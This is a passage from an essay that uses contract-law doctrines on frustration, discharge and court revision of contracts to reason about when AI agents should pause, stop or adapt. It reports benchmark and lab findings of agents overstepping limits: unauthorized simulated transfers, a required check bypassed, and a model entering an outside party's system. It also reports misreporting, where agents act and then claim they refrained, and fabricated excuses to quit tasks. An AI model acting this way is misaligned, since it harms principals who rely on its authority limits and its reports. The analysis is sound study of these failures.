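These figures only approximate a success rate. Some of the 195 cases presumably cite *Kel Kim* on a side issue, and a party with an obviously good claim may never go to court because the other side gives way. Johnston also thinks judges are right to be strict, and he describes some other states, notably Florida, as confused. Still, the count leaves little doubt that a New York promisor who takes a disputed claim to judgment will almost certainly lose.

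### Shops, weddings and conference rooms

Schwartz (2022), in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19*, called the coronavirus pandemic precisely the kind of event for which frustration of purpose exists, but reported that courts had rejected the defense "almost every time".

The clothing company Gap, for example, closed its American stores in March 2020 and stopped paying rent in April. New York allowed shops to reopen at half capacity in June. Gap kept two of its leased shops closed to browsing customers, but it offered curbside pickup and used both shops to fill online orders. The court held that the leases had not lost all their value, noting that Gap had reopened other Manhattan shops. It also found that the restrictions were not wholly unforeseeable, because the lease mentioned government controls in a public emergency.

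Tenants who pleaded impossibility had an even weaker case, because a tenant owes money and, as Johnston stresses, no lockdown stopped anyone from paying it. Prince Rupert's army had not stopped Jane from paying his rent either, in the 1647 case. Schwartz names one exception to these defeats, a Massachusetts decision that released the restaurant Caffé Nero from its rent while a state order barred indoor service.

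A clause that listed the event helped, but only as far as its wording went. One contract with a wedding venue allowed either side to cancel because of government regulations. The court let the wedding party cancel, but the venue kept a $3,875 fee that the contract called nonrefundable. Johnston also describes a dispute over conference rooms after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Hundreds of people had dropped out because they were afraid to travel, and the company that owed money for the rooms relied on a clause that mentioned terrorism. A federal court in Hawaii held that the company had to pay unless it could show a specific threat, since the country might fear terrorism indefinitely.

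The successful claims in New York and Massachusetts each rested on an official order. Neither promisor could have invented or exaggerated the order, and anyone could look it up.

### What a cheap excuse would cost

Posner explained in the coal case that a fixed price already divides the risk of market changes. Johnston gives an example of what a buyer loses if courts disturb that division. A buyer agrees to pay $75 for goods that will sell for either $50 or $100 on the delivery date, with equal chances. If courts always enforce the contract, she pays $75. If courts excuse the seller half the time when the price is $100, she pays $75 in three cases out of four and $100 in the fourth, or $81.25 on average. She also carries some of the uncertainty she signed the contract to avoid, so the promise is worth less to her from the start.

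A generous rule would also reward carelessness. Johnston imagines a cautious farmer who borrows money to plant her fields and can sow some of them with drought-resistant seed, which yields less in a wet year. If a severe drought released her from repaying the loan, she would sow less of that seed, and a drought would destroy more of her crop.

Promisors may also spend resources on getting out of their contracts. Givati and Kaplan (2023), in *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, call this spending "avoidance investments" and use it to explain the excuse doctrines. Their theory plausibly explains why judges want an outside event that upset an assumption both sides shared. A promisor can easily develop a private reason for wanting out, but cannot easily cause a hall fire or a canal closure unnoticed.

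Motive is hard to prove in any single case. *COVID-19 a Year Later*, a bulletin from the law firm Brach Eichler, describes a suit in which a landlord accused the convenience-store chain Wawa of using the pandemic to break a 20-year lease worth $7.2 million. Wawa had cited an environmental term in the lease, which the landlord called a pretext. That was only an allegation, but a court that sets a high bar for which events excuse performance has less need to determine the tenant's motive.

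Even a bad claim can be worth money if it is expensive to fight. Suppose a tenant owes a landlord $100,000 and has an excuse with a 10% chance of succeeding. If a trial would cost the landlord $40,000 that she cannot recover, she expects to lose $50,000 by fighting, so she should accept any settlement that costs her less. If judges dismiss such claims early, her chance of losing might fall to 1% and her legal bill to $5,000. The tenant could then get at most $6,000 off the debt by threatening to fight.

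### The case that judges are too strict

Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024), in *Excuse 2.0*, see an advantage in this pressure when a crisis strikes the whole economy. They argue that insurers cannot cover losses that hit everyone at once, and no tenant or landlord could have prevented the pandemic. If each side is equally likely to win at trial, they should settle by splitting the loss. A tenant close to bankruptcy has little to lose by going to trial, so the landlord will offer him better terms. More of the loss then falls on whoever can bear it, without the government having to work out who that is.

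Givati and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half of retailers received rent reductions early in the pandemic. In the 24 states they had data for, new contract suits fell by about 39% in 2020, though they do not claim that legal uncertainty caused the drop.

Johnston replies that insurers did sell pandemic cover for an extra premium, and that they could because losses varied widely. Some essential businesses prospered during the lockdowns, and South Dakota restricted businesses far less than New York did. But he accepts that only 30 to 40% of small and medium-sized businesses buy even ordinary interruption cover, and that thousands of small businesses failed.

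The survey is weak evidence that legal uncertainty leads parties to share losses, because tenants lost nearly every case that reached judgment. A landlord who cannot find another tenant has reason to lower the rent whatever the law is, and Givati and colleagues agree that many renegotiations would have happened anyway. They also distinguish economy-wide shocks from local disasters such as a fire, so their argument gives little support to a seller whose own costs have risen.

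Businesses seem able to tolerate the strict rule, since most of the firms in the study that Bayern reviewed kept it. Parties who want an easier exit can write one into their contract. Contracts to buy a company, for example, often let the buyer withdraw if the company suffers a "material adverse change", a lower bar than the near-total loss that frustration requires. Buyers still rarely succeed. According to Schwartz, no Delaware court found such a change until 2018.

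### Booking the dead hotel and dropping the live one

Applying this reasoning to AI agents is an inference, and it has to allow for a difference in motive. Businesses claim excuses too readily because an excuse saves them money, whereas an AI agent can err in either direction. It acts on a failed premise if it books the hotel that burned down, and it abandons an instruction that still holds if it drops the booking after one unanswered call to the hotel. Judges are strict because they worry about promisors who abandon promises that still bind them, but current evidence suggests that AI agents more often go ahead when they should not.

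Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks, such as handling reservations, files and payments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is identical except for one change that gives the agent a good reason not to act, such as contradictory instructions, a failed tool or two records that disagree. To pass that one, the agent must not take the decisive action and must either refuse or ask a question. Software checks what the agent did, and a language model grades its final message. An agent that always acts or always refuses never gets both tasks in a pair right.

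On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, passing 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out and 43.6% of those it should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should have declined (79.0%) than on those it should have carried out (76.5%).

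The models did worst when records conflicted, getting both halves right in only 28% of those pairs. When a problem appeared only during the work, in 74% of failures the agent had already seen the evidence and gone ahead. This fits Anthropic's finding that models can see signs of a failed premise and explain them away.

*AgentAbstain* is less informative about agents that give up too easily. The agents tested failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have carried out, but an agent can also fail by making a mistake, so the share they wrongly declined is at most 19.4% and probably well below it. The closest evidence of excessive refusal that Liu and colleagues mention is that safety training can teach chat models to refuse harmless requests.

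Training that reduces one error can increase the other. Across models and types of task, better performance at acting was weakly correlated with worse performance at holding back (−0.25). Later Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but somewhat worse at holding back.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. A language model wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Half the tasks contained a reason to stop, a far higher share than an agent would meet in ordinary work. The models date from before the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

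### Less proof to pause, more proof to go further

The agency rule on changed circumstances lets a legal agent pause on weaker grounds than a party needs to be excused from a contract, because the principal can repeat the order. Modest evidence should likewise be enough for an AI agent to stop and ask.

An agent can also treat a changed fact as permission to do more than its principal allowed, such as spending more, dealing with someone new or skipping a check. In one *AgentAbstain* task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noticed that a tool they needed to verify a payment was missing, then went ahead without the check and made unauthorized transfers of $500 in the simulation. The missing tool was a real change and a good reason to stop. In another task, Opus 4.7 avoided a required check by using a different tool.

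How much proof an agent needs should therefore depend on what it proposes to do next. If it claims that the hotel is full and only wants to stop and tell the company, one failed search is enough. If it wants to book the hotel across the street for €24,000, it should confirm with the first hotel that no rooms are left. It must also point to something from the company that allows a substitute, because the agent gains no new authority even if the first hotel really is full. Dropping the task for good requires more care than pausing it, since 40 guests may be counting on the rooms.

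A pause does little harm only if the company knows about it. In the *AgentAbstain* runs where agents should have held back, they stopped without clearly saying so 17.8% of the time, which in this example would leave the company believing it had rooms. In another 2.6% of those runs, they took the action and then claimed to have refrained, which is the worst outcome because the company would have no reason to check.

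### When pausing becomes a way to avoid work

If the bar for pausing is low, an agent can avoid finishing any task by finding a doubt in it, and describe its idleness as caution. The pauses would also annoy users, since Anthropic's employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained to ask fewer questions.

To estimate the cost of needless pauses, suppose an agent handles 1,000 bookings like the one in the hotel example, 20 of which rest on a failed premise. It catches 60% of those, about the average in *AgentAbstain*, and wrongly pauses on 10% of the rest (an invented figure). It then pauses 110 times, 12 of them correctly. At €30 for each answer, the pauses cost €3,300, and the 12 correct ones prevent €259,200 of wasted bookings.

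By that arithmetic, even an overcautious agent is worth having. But with 98 false alarms and 12 real ones, the manager may stop reading the warnings, and the useful ones would then do no good.

Making each pause harder to abuse is better than requiring near-certainty before a pause, since the agent already misses eight dead bookings, which cost €172,800 in this example. The agent can keep working on whatever the doubt does not affect, such as comparing cancellation terms or drafting the message to guests. Once the company has answered, the agent should not raise the same doubt again unless something new happens. It also has to report in time. If it notices a problem on Monday but mentions it five minutes before a free hold expires on Friday, it has in effect decided to give up the rooms.

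The company or the developer can also check for avoidance by giving an agent paired tasks, as Liu and colleagues did. A careful agent should pause when the hotel has closed and book when it is open. If it pauses in both cases, its caution has little to do with whether the hotel has closed.

### What the agent should have to show

The strictness of the courts suggests what a claim of changed circumstances should contain, even when the agent only wants to pause.

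The agent should name an event. New York judges excuse a party under a force majeure clause only if the clause specifically includes what happened. The Hawaii court required a specific threat, not a general fear of travel. An agent should say what changed, when it changed, and which part of the instruction depended on it, rather than just saying that the situation has become uncertain.

The agent should also attach evidence that someone else can check, such as the hotel's closure notice or a reply from its reservations desk. Its own estimate that the hotel is probably closed does not count. If the agent only wants to pause, it should not have to prove the closure. A dead phone line is worth reporting, as long as the agent reports only that the line is dead, but it is not enough evidence for the agent to do more than pause.

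Finally, the reason should not depend on what the agent would prefer. Gap's claim that its shops had become useless was hard to believe while it was filling orders from them. An agent's conduct can likewise contradict its report. If it says that the hotel's website is down, but has just downloaded the dinner menu from that site, the company should wonder whether the agent failed to complete the booking form. The company can also ask whether the agent would have stopped for the same reason if stopping had meant more work. If an agent gives up on a slow website when it has to make a booking, but waits for the same website when it only has to cancel one, the slow website is not the real reason it gave up.

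The company can lower or raise the bar for excuse in advance, as buyers of companies do. It might write "stop if the rate goes above €190" or "book even if the restaurant is closed". The agent then has less to interpret, and the manager has less reason to suspect its motives. Where the instruction doesn't cover the situation, a useful report might be: "At 10:40 today the hotel's booking page showed no rooms for our dates. I have attached a screenshot and have not booked anything." A manager can check that in a minute, but she can't check a message that the booking "may no longer be suitable in light of recent developments".

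## Stopping: discharge, and settling what was already done

A manager who checks the agent's screenshot may agree that the booking cannot go ahead. The agent then has to stop, but it may already have paid a deposit, hired a minibus and written to the guests. English courts had to deal with similar half-finished arrangements after the coronation was postponed, and judges and Parliament did not find a tolerable way to settle them until 1943.

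### A contract that ends by itself

In English law, as the case of the sunken barge showed, frustration ends a contract automatically, so neither side can insist on continuing it. After a breach, however, the injured party can often choose between ending the contract and holding the other side to it.

Frustration also ends a contract only from the time of the frustrating event. In *Chandler v. Webster* (1904), another coronation case, Lord Collins said that such a contract "remains a perfectly good contract up to that point", so anything the parties had already done under it was rightly done. Griffith had been better off, because his contract was void from the start. When a later event cuts a valid contract short, nobody has broken it and nobody owes damages, but one side may be holding the other's money, and the parties still have to settle who keeps what.

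Chandler hired a first-floor room at 7 Pall Mall from Webster for £141 15s, planning to put up a stand and sell seats for the procession. His letter of 10 June 1902 described the whole sum as "now due", but he had paid only £100 when the King fell ill. He sued to recover the £100. The Court of Appeal refused and held that he also owed the other £41 15s, because it had become payable before the procession was called off. Henry, who had hired rooms on the same street, did not have to pay his last £50, which fell due on the day the news came.

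Lawyers summed up the rule in the phrase "the loss lies where it falls". It was easy to understand and apply, and parties who disliked it could agree on a different one. But it made the outcome depend on the payment date, which the parties had probably chosen without considering that the procession might be cancelled. Lord Atkin, as a judge of the Court of Appeal, doubted whether any two business people would agree to such a rule. Lord Shaw, in a Scottish appeal reported in 1924, said that the maxim "works well enough among tricksters, gamblers and thieves".

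### Machines for Vilna

The rule lasted until the House of Lords decided *Fibrosa Spolka Akcyjna v. Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour, Ld* (1943). In July 1939 Fairbairn, a manufacturer in Leeds, agreed to make special flax-combing machines for Fibrosa, a company in Vilna, then in Poland. The price was £4,800, with £1,600 payable with the order, but Fibrosa paid only £1,000. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and Britain declared war two days later. On 7 September Fibrosa's agents asked for the £1,000 back, and Fairbairn refused because it had already done considerable work on the machines.

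Fibrosa first argued that the contract was still in force because one clause promised a reasonable extension of time if war delayed delivery. Viscount Simon, who gave the first judgment, read the clause as covering only minor delays, and this war was an indefinite interruption. Besides, no British firm could lawfully deliver to a German-occupied port.

The remaining question was whether the buyer could recover the £1,000. Collins had reasoned in *Chandler* that the contract was good until the procession became impossible, so the customer had received a valid promise for his money. Simon agreed that the contract had been good until then, but thought that a buyer pays for the performance of a promise and not merely for the promise. His example was a man who pays for a horse that the seller will deliver once it has been shod. If the horse dies before the shoeing, the buyer gets his money back,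 although he had the seller's promise all along. The law, rather than any term of the contract, gives him this claim because he paid for something and got none of it.

The Lords overruled *Chandler*, and Fibrosa recovered its £1,000. Simon admitted that the new rule could be unfair to a seller who, through no fault of his own, had to repay the whole advance after spending it or nearly finishing the work. He thought only Parliament could provide for dividing the money. The buyer also recovered either the whole payment or none of it. In *Whincup v. Hughes* (1871), a master had taken a payment to train an apprentice for six years and died partway through. His executors kept all of it, because the apprentice had received some of the training.

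### What Parliament changed

The *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* dealt with both problems. Under section 1(2), a party can recover money it paid before the frustrating event, whether or not it received anything in return, and no longer has to pay sums that were already due. But if the other party had spent money on performing the contract before the event, the court may let it keep or collect money to cover those expenses, if it considers this just. The amount is limited to what that party spent or the total already paid or due, whichever is less.

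Suppose the Act had applied to Fibrosa's order, with £1,000 paid and £600 due. If Fairbairn had spent £1,300, the court could have let it keep the £1,000 and collect another £300. If it had spent £2,000, it could have received at most £1,600 under this subsection. If it had asked for no advance payment, it would have received nothing.

The same limit would have kept the concert promoters in *Taylor v. Caldwell* from recovering what they spent on advertising. They owed the payments under the contract, so no money was due to them from which a court could cover their expenses. The rule protects whoever had bargained for payment in advance, which makes some sense for a supplier but is hard to defend as a general measure of fairness.

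The High Court's *Gamerco SA v ICM Fair Warning (Agency) Ltd* (1995) shows how much discretion a judge has over expenses. Gamerco, a Spanish promoter, had booked Guns N' Roses to play a Madrid stadium on 4 July 1992. A report of 30 June led the authorities to withdraw the stadium's permit, and Gamerco learned of the withdrawal two days before the concert. It had already paid the band's company $412,500. (A case digest, *Gamerco SA v ICM/Fair Warning (Agency) Ltd*, gives the guaranteed fee as $1.1 million or 90% of net ticket sales.) Both sides had spent money on preparations, but Mr Justice Garland ordered the band's company to return the whole $412,500 and allowed it nothing for its expenses.

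A journal note on the case, *Frustration, Restitution and the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*, calls the Act's provisions "rather limited and arbitrary". The result still seems fair enough. Gamerco could not recover its own costs under section 1(2), so if the band had kept part of the advance, Gamerco would have paid for both sides' preparations. But nobody could have predicted the figure, since the Act contains no formula and a judge may allow all of the expenses or none.

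Under section 1(3), if one side's work gave the other a valuable benefit other than money before the frustrating event, the court can award a just sum up to the value of that benefit. The main case is *BP v. Hunt*. *Unjust Enrichment in the Commercial Court* (Salzedo, 2023) ranks it among the three most important unjust enrichment cases that Mr Justice Robert Goff decided in that court. Hunt owned an oil concession in Libya, and BP paid for exploring and developing it in return for a share. The field proved very valuable, and Hunt had received a good deal of oil from it by the time the Libyan government expropriated BP's half. Goff gave judgment for BP after a 57-day trial, according to the report of the final appeal in vLex's *BP Exploration Company (Libya) Ltd v Hunt*.

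Goff first identified and valued the benefit, then decided what sum was just. He treated the benefit as what Hunt ended up with, not the work BP had done, which matters when the frustrating event destroys the work. In *Appleby v. Myers* (1867), a contractor was putting machinery into a building, with payment due on completion, when fire destroyed the premises. The contractor got nothing, and on Goff's reading he would get nothing under the Act either, because the fire left the owner with no benefit to value.

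The wording arguably favors the contractor more than that. Section 1(3) applies if a party obtained a valuable benefit *before* the contract ended, and half-installed machinery is worth something on the day before a fire. The effect of the event matters only later, as one of the factors a judge weighs in fixing the just sum. On that reading, the court could still award the contractor something. Some scholars are dissatisfied enough with the Act to want Parliament to repeal it and restore the law as it stood just before it.

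American law leaves more to the judge. Under section 272 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, either party may recover the value of benefits it has conferred. If the ordinary rules would still leave an injustice, the court may grant relief "on such terms as justice requires", which can include protecting money that a party spent in reliance on the contract. An American court could therefore make the owners of a burned music hall share the promoters' advertising bill, which the English Act gives no power to do. (The same phrase has encouraged arguments that courts may revise a contract and keep it going.)

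### One exit that worked and another that failed

An AI agent has no equivalent of automatic discharge. It keeps working toward its goal until it decides to stop or someone stops it, so it matters a great deal whether it can stop easily. Anthropic tested this on its internal research model, whose assigned target shut down partway through the task.

For the replays, Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it end the task with a particular command if it believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification, and Anthropic promised not to penalize it. When the replay began as the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns in every case. When the replay began later, while the model was weighing whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

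Anthropic concludes that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to engage systems that might be real. The gap between the two results may have another cause. By the later point, the model had taken more than a hundred further actions and was considering a theory about where else the answer might be, rather than the loss of its target. If that explains the gap, an exit works best when the agent can take it as soon as the premise fails, before it commits to a new plan. The replays cannot show whether this is the cause, because the situations also differed in other ways.

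The experiment also does not show that the model would use the exit only when it should, because Anthropic reports no replay in which the target was still running and the exit was available. An agent that quit every task would have scored 100% too.

The demand for a justification is meant to guard against that, and there is some reason to think it is needed. While Anthropic was training Mythos 5, an automated classifier flagged roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes for mild biased reasoning. In nearly a fifth of those, the model had made up an excuse to give up. In one example it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and declared it impossible anyway. Such excuses appeared in well under 1% of all episodes, but requiring a justification would do little to keep them rare if nobody read it.

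Anthropic left tasks that reward accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now doubts that those tasks made models lazy. In a later comparison, a version of Mythos 5 trained with a wider range of exercises in respecting boundaries did better on Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 against 4.1 for the released model.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had cut off its own target had an abort command that did not work. It kept trying to give up, but it also looked for other permitted ways to reach the target and then entered an outside party's system. The session ended only when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it could read and write. Whenever Anthropic later asked what authorized it to engage those systems, the model answered that the exercise did.

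Anthropic is less worried by this incident than by the others, largely because the model tried so often to stop. That seems fair, since the model's first decision was right. But an agent does not regain its authority to act because its attempt to stop fails. The model could have answered every further prompt by briefly reporting that the target was gone and the abort command had failed, and taken no other action until the budget ran out. The failed command did not oblige it to find another target. Whoever gives an agent a way to stop should check that it works and that using it counts as an acceptable result, since a grader who counted only completed tasks would have marked such a run as wasted.

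### What an agent has to do in order to stop

Unlike the owners of the music hall, an AI agent often cannot stop by doing nothing, because things it has started will continue without it or remain half finished. The following is an inference from the cases, which were about money between two businesses.

Suppose the agent is moving the conference's guest list from one system to another when it learns that the company is about to abandon the new system. If the agent stops at once, the names will be split between the two systems and nobody will have a complete list. Before stopping, it should restore a complete list, either by finishing the move or by going back to the last full copy, whichever changes less. It should also deal with a payment it scheduled for Friday, since the payment will go out whether or not the agent is still working.

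The agent also has to return what it has not used. If the company put €21,600 on a prepaid card for the hotel, the balance belongs to the company again, and the agent should not keep it for another booking. Mostly, though, the agent will return access, such as the card number and the password to the company's travel account. An agent that still holds these after the task ends could act on authority it no longer has.

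Collins's view that earlier acts remain rightly done is a reason not to undo too much. An agent that learns of the fire might want to reverse everything connected with the hotel, including the minibus from the airport and the message telling guests the dates. But the conference is still on, so the guests will need to get from the airport to wherever they sleep. The agent should leave the minibus booked and tell the company the deadline for free cancellation. If the premise was false from the start, as in Griffith's case, more of the agent's earlier steps may have been mistakes. Even then, the company should decide which to reverse, because other people may have relied on them.

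Above all, the agent should not delete its correspondence with the hotel. Under the 1943 Act the settlement depends on what each side had paid, owed and spent before the event, so the company will need dated records of all three. The agent's report should give the same information and list anything still running.

### A €5,000 deposit

Suppose the agent has booked the 40 rooms for €21,600 under a contract governed by English law. The terms required €5,000 on booking, which the agent paid, and another €5,000 on 1 May, which a banking delay has held up. The rest was due after the stay. On 3 May the hotel burns down through nobody's fault. The hotel had already spent €1,200 on extra beds for the group, and the terms do not mention fire. The table shows what the company would lose under each stage of the law.

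| Rule | The €5,000 already paid | The €5,000 due but unpaid | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chandler* (1904) | The hotel keeps it | The company still owes it | €10,000 |
| *Fibrosa* (1943) | The hotel returns it | Probably not payable, since the hotel would have to return it | Nothing |
| 1943 Act | The hotel returns it, but may keep up to €1,200 if the court thinks that just | No longer payable | Between nothing and €1,200 |

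The hotel's insurer may pay for the beds, but under section 1(5) a court must ignore that money unless the contract or a statute required the insurance. A judge might still allow the hotel nothing, as in *Gamerco*.

If the company had paid both installments and the fire had broken out after the guests' first night, the *Fibrosa* rule might have given the company nothing back, because it had received part of what it paid for. A court could avoid this result by treating each night as a separate bargain. Under the Act, the company could reclaim the €10,000, and the hotel could claim a just sum for the night, which was worth €7,200 at the agreed rate. The company would then get back about €2,800, less anything the court allowed for the beds.

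An agent that concludes from the 1943 Act that the second installment is no longer payable should leave it to the company to argue this to the hotel. The company may have reasons to be generous and may know of a term the agent has missed. But the agent can hold back the late transfer it set up itself and report this the same day, along with any late-payment charge. If the company decides to pay after all, the delay will have done little harm, whereas money sent to a burned hotel may be hard to recover.

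The agent may ask the hotel what it intends to do about the deposit. The hotel might offer €3,800 in full settlement, or a voucher for €5,000 at its sister hotel in another city. The first offer is close to what a court might order, since it leaves the hotel with exactly the cost of the beds. But accepting it would give up the company's claim to the other €1,200, and accepting the voucher would amount to buying something the company never asked for. The agent should relay both offers to the company and accept neither.

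The deposit also affects what the company can afford next. The hotel across the street costs €24,000, which is within the €25,000 budget, but booking it would bring the company's spending to €29,000 for one set of rooms until the €5,000 deposit comes back. The agent should report that figure alongside the new hotel's price, because a manager who sees only the €24,000 may think the budget still covers everything.

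## Adapting: substitutes, partial performance and terms revised by a court

A company that recovers its deposit from a burned hotel still has to find rooms for its 40 guests. When a contract runs into trouble, a buyer who needs the goods would often rather have them late, or by another route, than have a refund. Some rules in American law keep a contract going in a changed form, and a few judges have gone further and written new terms. An AI agent likewise has to know how much of its instruction it can change by itself.

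### Wheat for a ship that never sailed

Section 2-614 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies when, without either party's fault, the agreed loading facilities fail, the agreed type of carrier becomes unavailable, or the agreed manner of delivery becomes commercially impracticable. If a commercially reasonable substitute is available, the seller must offer it and the buyer must accept it.

The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, sets the limits by whether the failure concerns "an incidental matter" or the heart of the agreement, and it illustrates them with two older cases. In a California case of 1919, a seller had agreed to deliver wheat to a Kosmos steamer at Seattle, but the war led the line to cancel its sailings. The buyer could still demand the wheat at the warehouse on the line's loading dock. In a New York case of 1914, a seller had promised spruce from a particular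 tract, and a fire destroyed the trees. The seller was excused, although other people presumably had spruce for sale.

The comment also requires true impracticability, so a seller can't switch to another shipping line merely because it is cheaper. If the parties named no facilities, the normal ones become part of the agreement.

### Part of the goods, or all of them later

Under section 2-615(b), as Vermont's legislature publishes it, a seller who can still deliver part of what he promised must divide his output among his customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable". He may include regular customers who have no current contract, and his own needs for further manufacture.

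Suppose a chemical plant has promised 500, 300 and 200 tons to three buyers, and an explosion cuts its output from 1,000 tons to 600. If it divides the loss in proportion, the buyers get 300, 180 and 120 tons. If it also includes a regular customer who has no contract but usually takes 200 tons, everyone gets half their promised or usual amount, and the three buyers with contracts receive 500 tons in total instead of 600. The Code lets the plant protect its relationship with the regular customer at the expense of the buyers with contracts, as long as a court would call the division fair.

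If a contract is for particular goods and a fire damages some of them, the buyer may inspect what survives, then either abandon the contract or take the remaining goods "at a fair adjustment", according to the official comment to section 2-613, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes. A buyer of 100 cases of wine who learns that 30 have burned might take the other 70 at a lower price, or might abandon the contract because he needs all 100 for a wedding.

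Section 270 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a broader rule for partial impracticability. A caterer who promised a dinner and a fireworks display must still serve the dinner after the city bans fireworks, if the dinner is a substantial part of the whole. If the dinner is only a minor part, the customer can still insist on it by agreeing to pay the full price.

Under Section 269, a temporary obstacle suspends a duty while it lasts, and ends the duty only if performing afterwards would be materially more burdensome than it would have been without the interruption. The film cowboy Gene Autry left his studio for military service in 1942, and the California Supreme Court held in 1947 that he did not have to resume the old contract on his return. A two-day port strike, by contrast, would rarely do more than delay a shipment.

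### A judge writes a price formula

These rules change how or when a party performs, or how much it must deliver. They do not let a judge set a new price for the same performance. Judge Teitelbaum (1980) did set a new price for a smelting contract in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.*, in the federal court in western Pennsylvania.

In December 1967 the aluminum producer Alcoa agreed to turn Essex's alumina, a refined ore, into molten aluminum at its plant in Warrick, Indiana. The contract ran until 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. The price had several parts with separate adjustments. According to vLex's extract from the opinion, 3 cents of the original price per pound followed the Wholesale Price Index for industrial commodities, and another 3 cents followed an index of hourly wages. The first adjustment was meant to track Alcoa's costs other than labor. The total could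 not exceed 65% of a published market price for aluminum. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Aluminum Company Of America v. Essex Group, Inc*, the indexing was meant to give Alcoa a net income of 4 cents a pound.

Electricity is the main nonlabor cost of smelting. After 1973, oil prices and pollution controls made the price of power rise much faster than the index. Alcoa expected to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract, while Essex was buying its metal at far below the market price.

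The judge found that the parties had expected Alcoa's profit to vary between 1 and 7 cents a pound. He could have released Alcoa, but Essex would then have lost the long-term supply it had bargained for. Instead, he ordered that Essex pay the contract price or a price giving Alcoa a profit of 1 cent a pound, whichever was higher, but never more than the 65% ceiling:

price = min(ceiling, max(contract price, Alcoa's cost + 1 cent)).

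Suppose, using invented figures, that the contract formula gives 22 cents a pound and the ceiling is 40. If smelting costs Alcoa 15 cents, Essex pays 22, as before. If it costs 30, Essex pays 31. If it costs 45, Essex pays 40 and Alcoa loses 5 cents a pound. The judge returned Alcoa to the worst result both sides had expected, and Essex kept the rest of its good bargain.

LexPlug's *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group, Inc. Case Brief* lists three grounds for the decision: mutual mistake, impracticability and frustration of purpose. Mutual mistake is the most doubtful. The judge treated the parties' belief that the index suited their needs as an error about a fact in 1967. But the index had tracked costs well enough in the past and failed because of later events, so the mistake looks more like a bad prediction.

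The contract also capped the price Essex would pay but set no minimum for Alcoa. A stricter judge would have concluded that Alcoa had accepted the risk of losses. Teitelbaum thought the parties had considered losses this large too remote to negotiate about. His reading is plausible for such a carefully indexed contract, though a court could explain almost any missing clause the same way.

American courts have rarely followed the decision. The parties settled while an appeal was pending, so no higher court endorsed it. Most judges also regard a price clause as a division of risk, as Posner did in the coal case six years later. Reformation, the remedy Alcoa asked for, traditionally corrects a document that misstates what the parties agreed, and nobody claimed that the written contract had omitted an agreed minimum profit. The new formula also depended on Alcoa's actual costs, which the two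 companies could have argued about every year until 1988.

### Adjustment in Germany and refusal in England

German courts began revising contracts after the First World War, when inflation made fixed prices nearly worthless. The rule has been in Section 313 of the German Civil Code since 2002. A party can demand adjustment if the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed seriously, if the parties would not have made the same contract had they foreseen the change, and if it would be unreasonable to hold that party to the original terms. A court must consider how the contract and the law had divided the risk. Termination is available only if adjustment is impossible or too much to ask of one side.

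In January 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a clothing shop in Saxony that the state had closed from 19 March to 19 April 2020. The tenant had not paid its April rent of €7,854. A trial court ordered full payment. An appeal court in Dresden reduced the sum to about €3,720, reasoning that neither side was responsible for the pandemic and they should share the loss.

The Federal Court agreed that the tenant could claim an adjustment but rejected a standard half-and-half split. The lower court had to consider the sales lost at that particular shop, how the tenant could have limited its loss, and any state aid or insurance money. The tenant did not have to prove that the closure threatened its survival. This approach is more careful than an even split, but it is expensive for a dispute over one month's rent.

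English judges don't claim the power to revise a contract's terms. In a case reported in 1952, the Court of Appeal had released a cinema company from a contract for newsreels after an unexpected turn of events. The House of Lords reversed the decision, and Viscount Simon denied that judges could loosen the words of a contract because that seemed just. English law has no doctrine of temporary frustration either. In 2021 a High Court judge held that cinema and shop tenants owed their landlords rent for periods of forced closure. In 2022 Parliament passed a temporary statute that let arbitrators, rather than courts, reduce or write off some pandemic rent debts.

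### Hillman and Dawson

Robert Hillman defended revision by courts in *Court Adjustment of Long-Term Contracts* (1987). If neither party accepted the risk of an upheaval, strict enforcement puts the whole loss on one of them, and discharge often puts it on the other. Companies that deal with each other for decades usually expect to make some concessions when conditions change, so in Hillman's view a court that adjusts the terms may come closer to their understanding than one that strictly enforces the contract or discharges it.

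In *Judicial Revision of Frustrated Contracts* (1984), John Dawson attacked the *Alcoa* decision. He argued that nothing in a judge's training prepares him to write a business agreement, and that a court has no authority to bind people to terms they never accepted. He thought that if a contract has really failed, the court should end it, settle what each side has already received, and leave the parties free to make a new one.

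Hillman is persuasive about contracts like Alcoa's, where the parties recorded enough of their expectations for the judge to use their own numbers. For most contracts, Dawson's objection is stronger. The Dresden court could find no better figure than one half, and the Federal Court's corrected method requires a small audit. But both Hillman and Dawson assume that whoever revises the terms is independent of the parties.

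### A party that writes its own terms

Extending these rules to AI agents is an inference. Alcoa could not raise its price on its own. It had to sue, Essex could challenge its cost figures, and a judge with nothing to gain had to give reasons that Essex could appeal. An AI agent that reads a €25,000 budget as €27,000 because hotel prices have risen skips all of these steps and sets the new terms itself.

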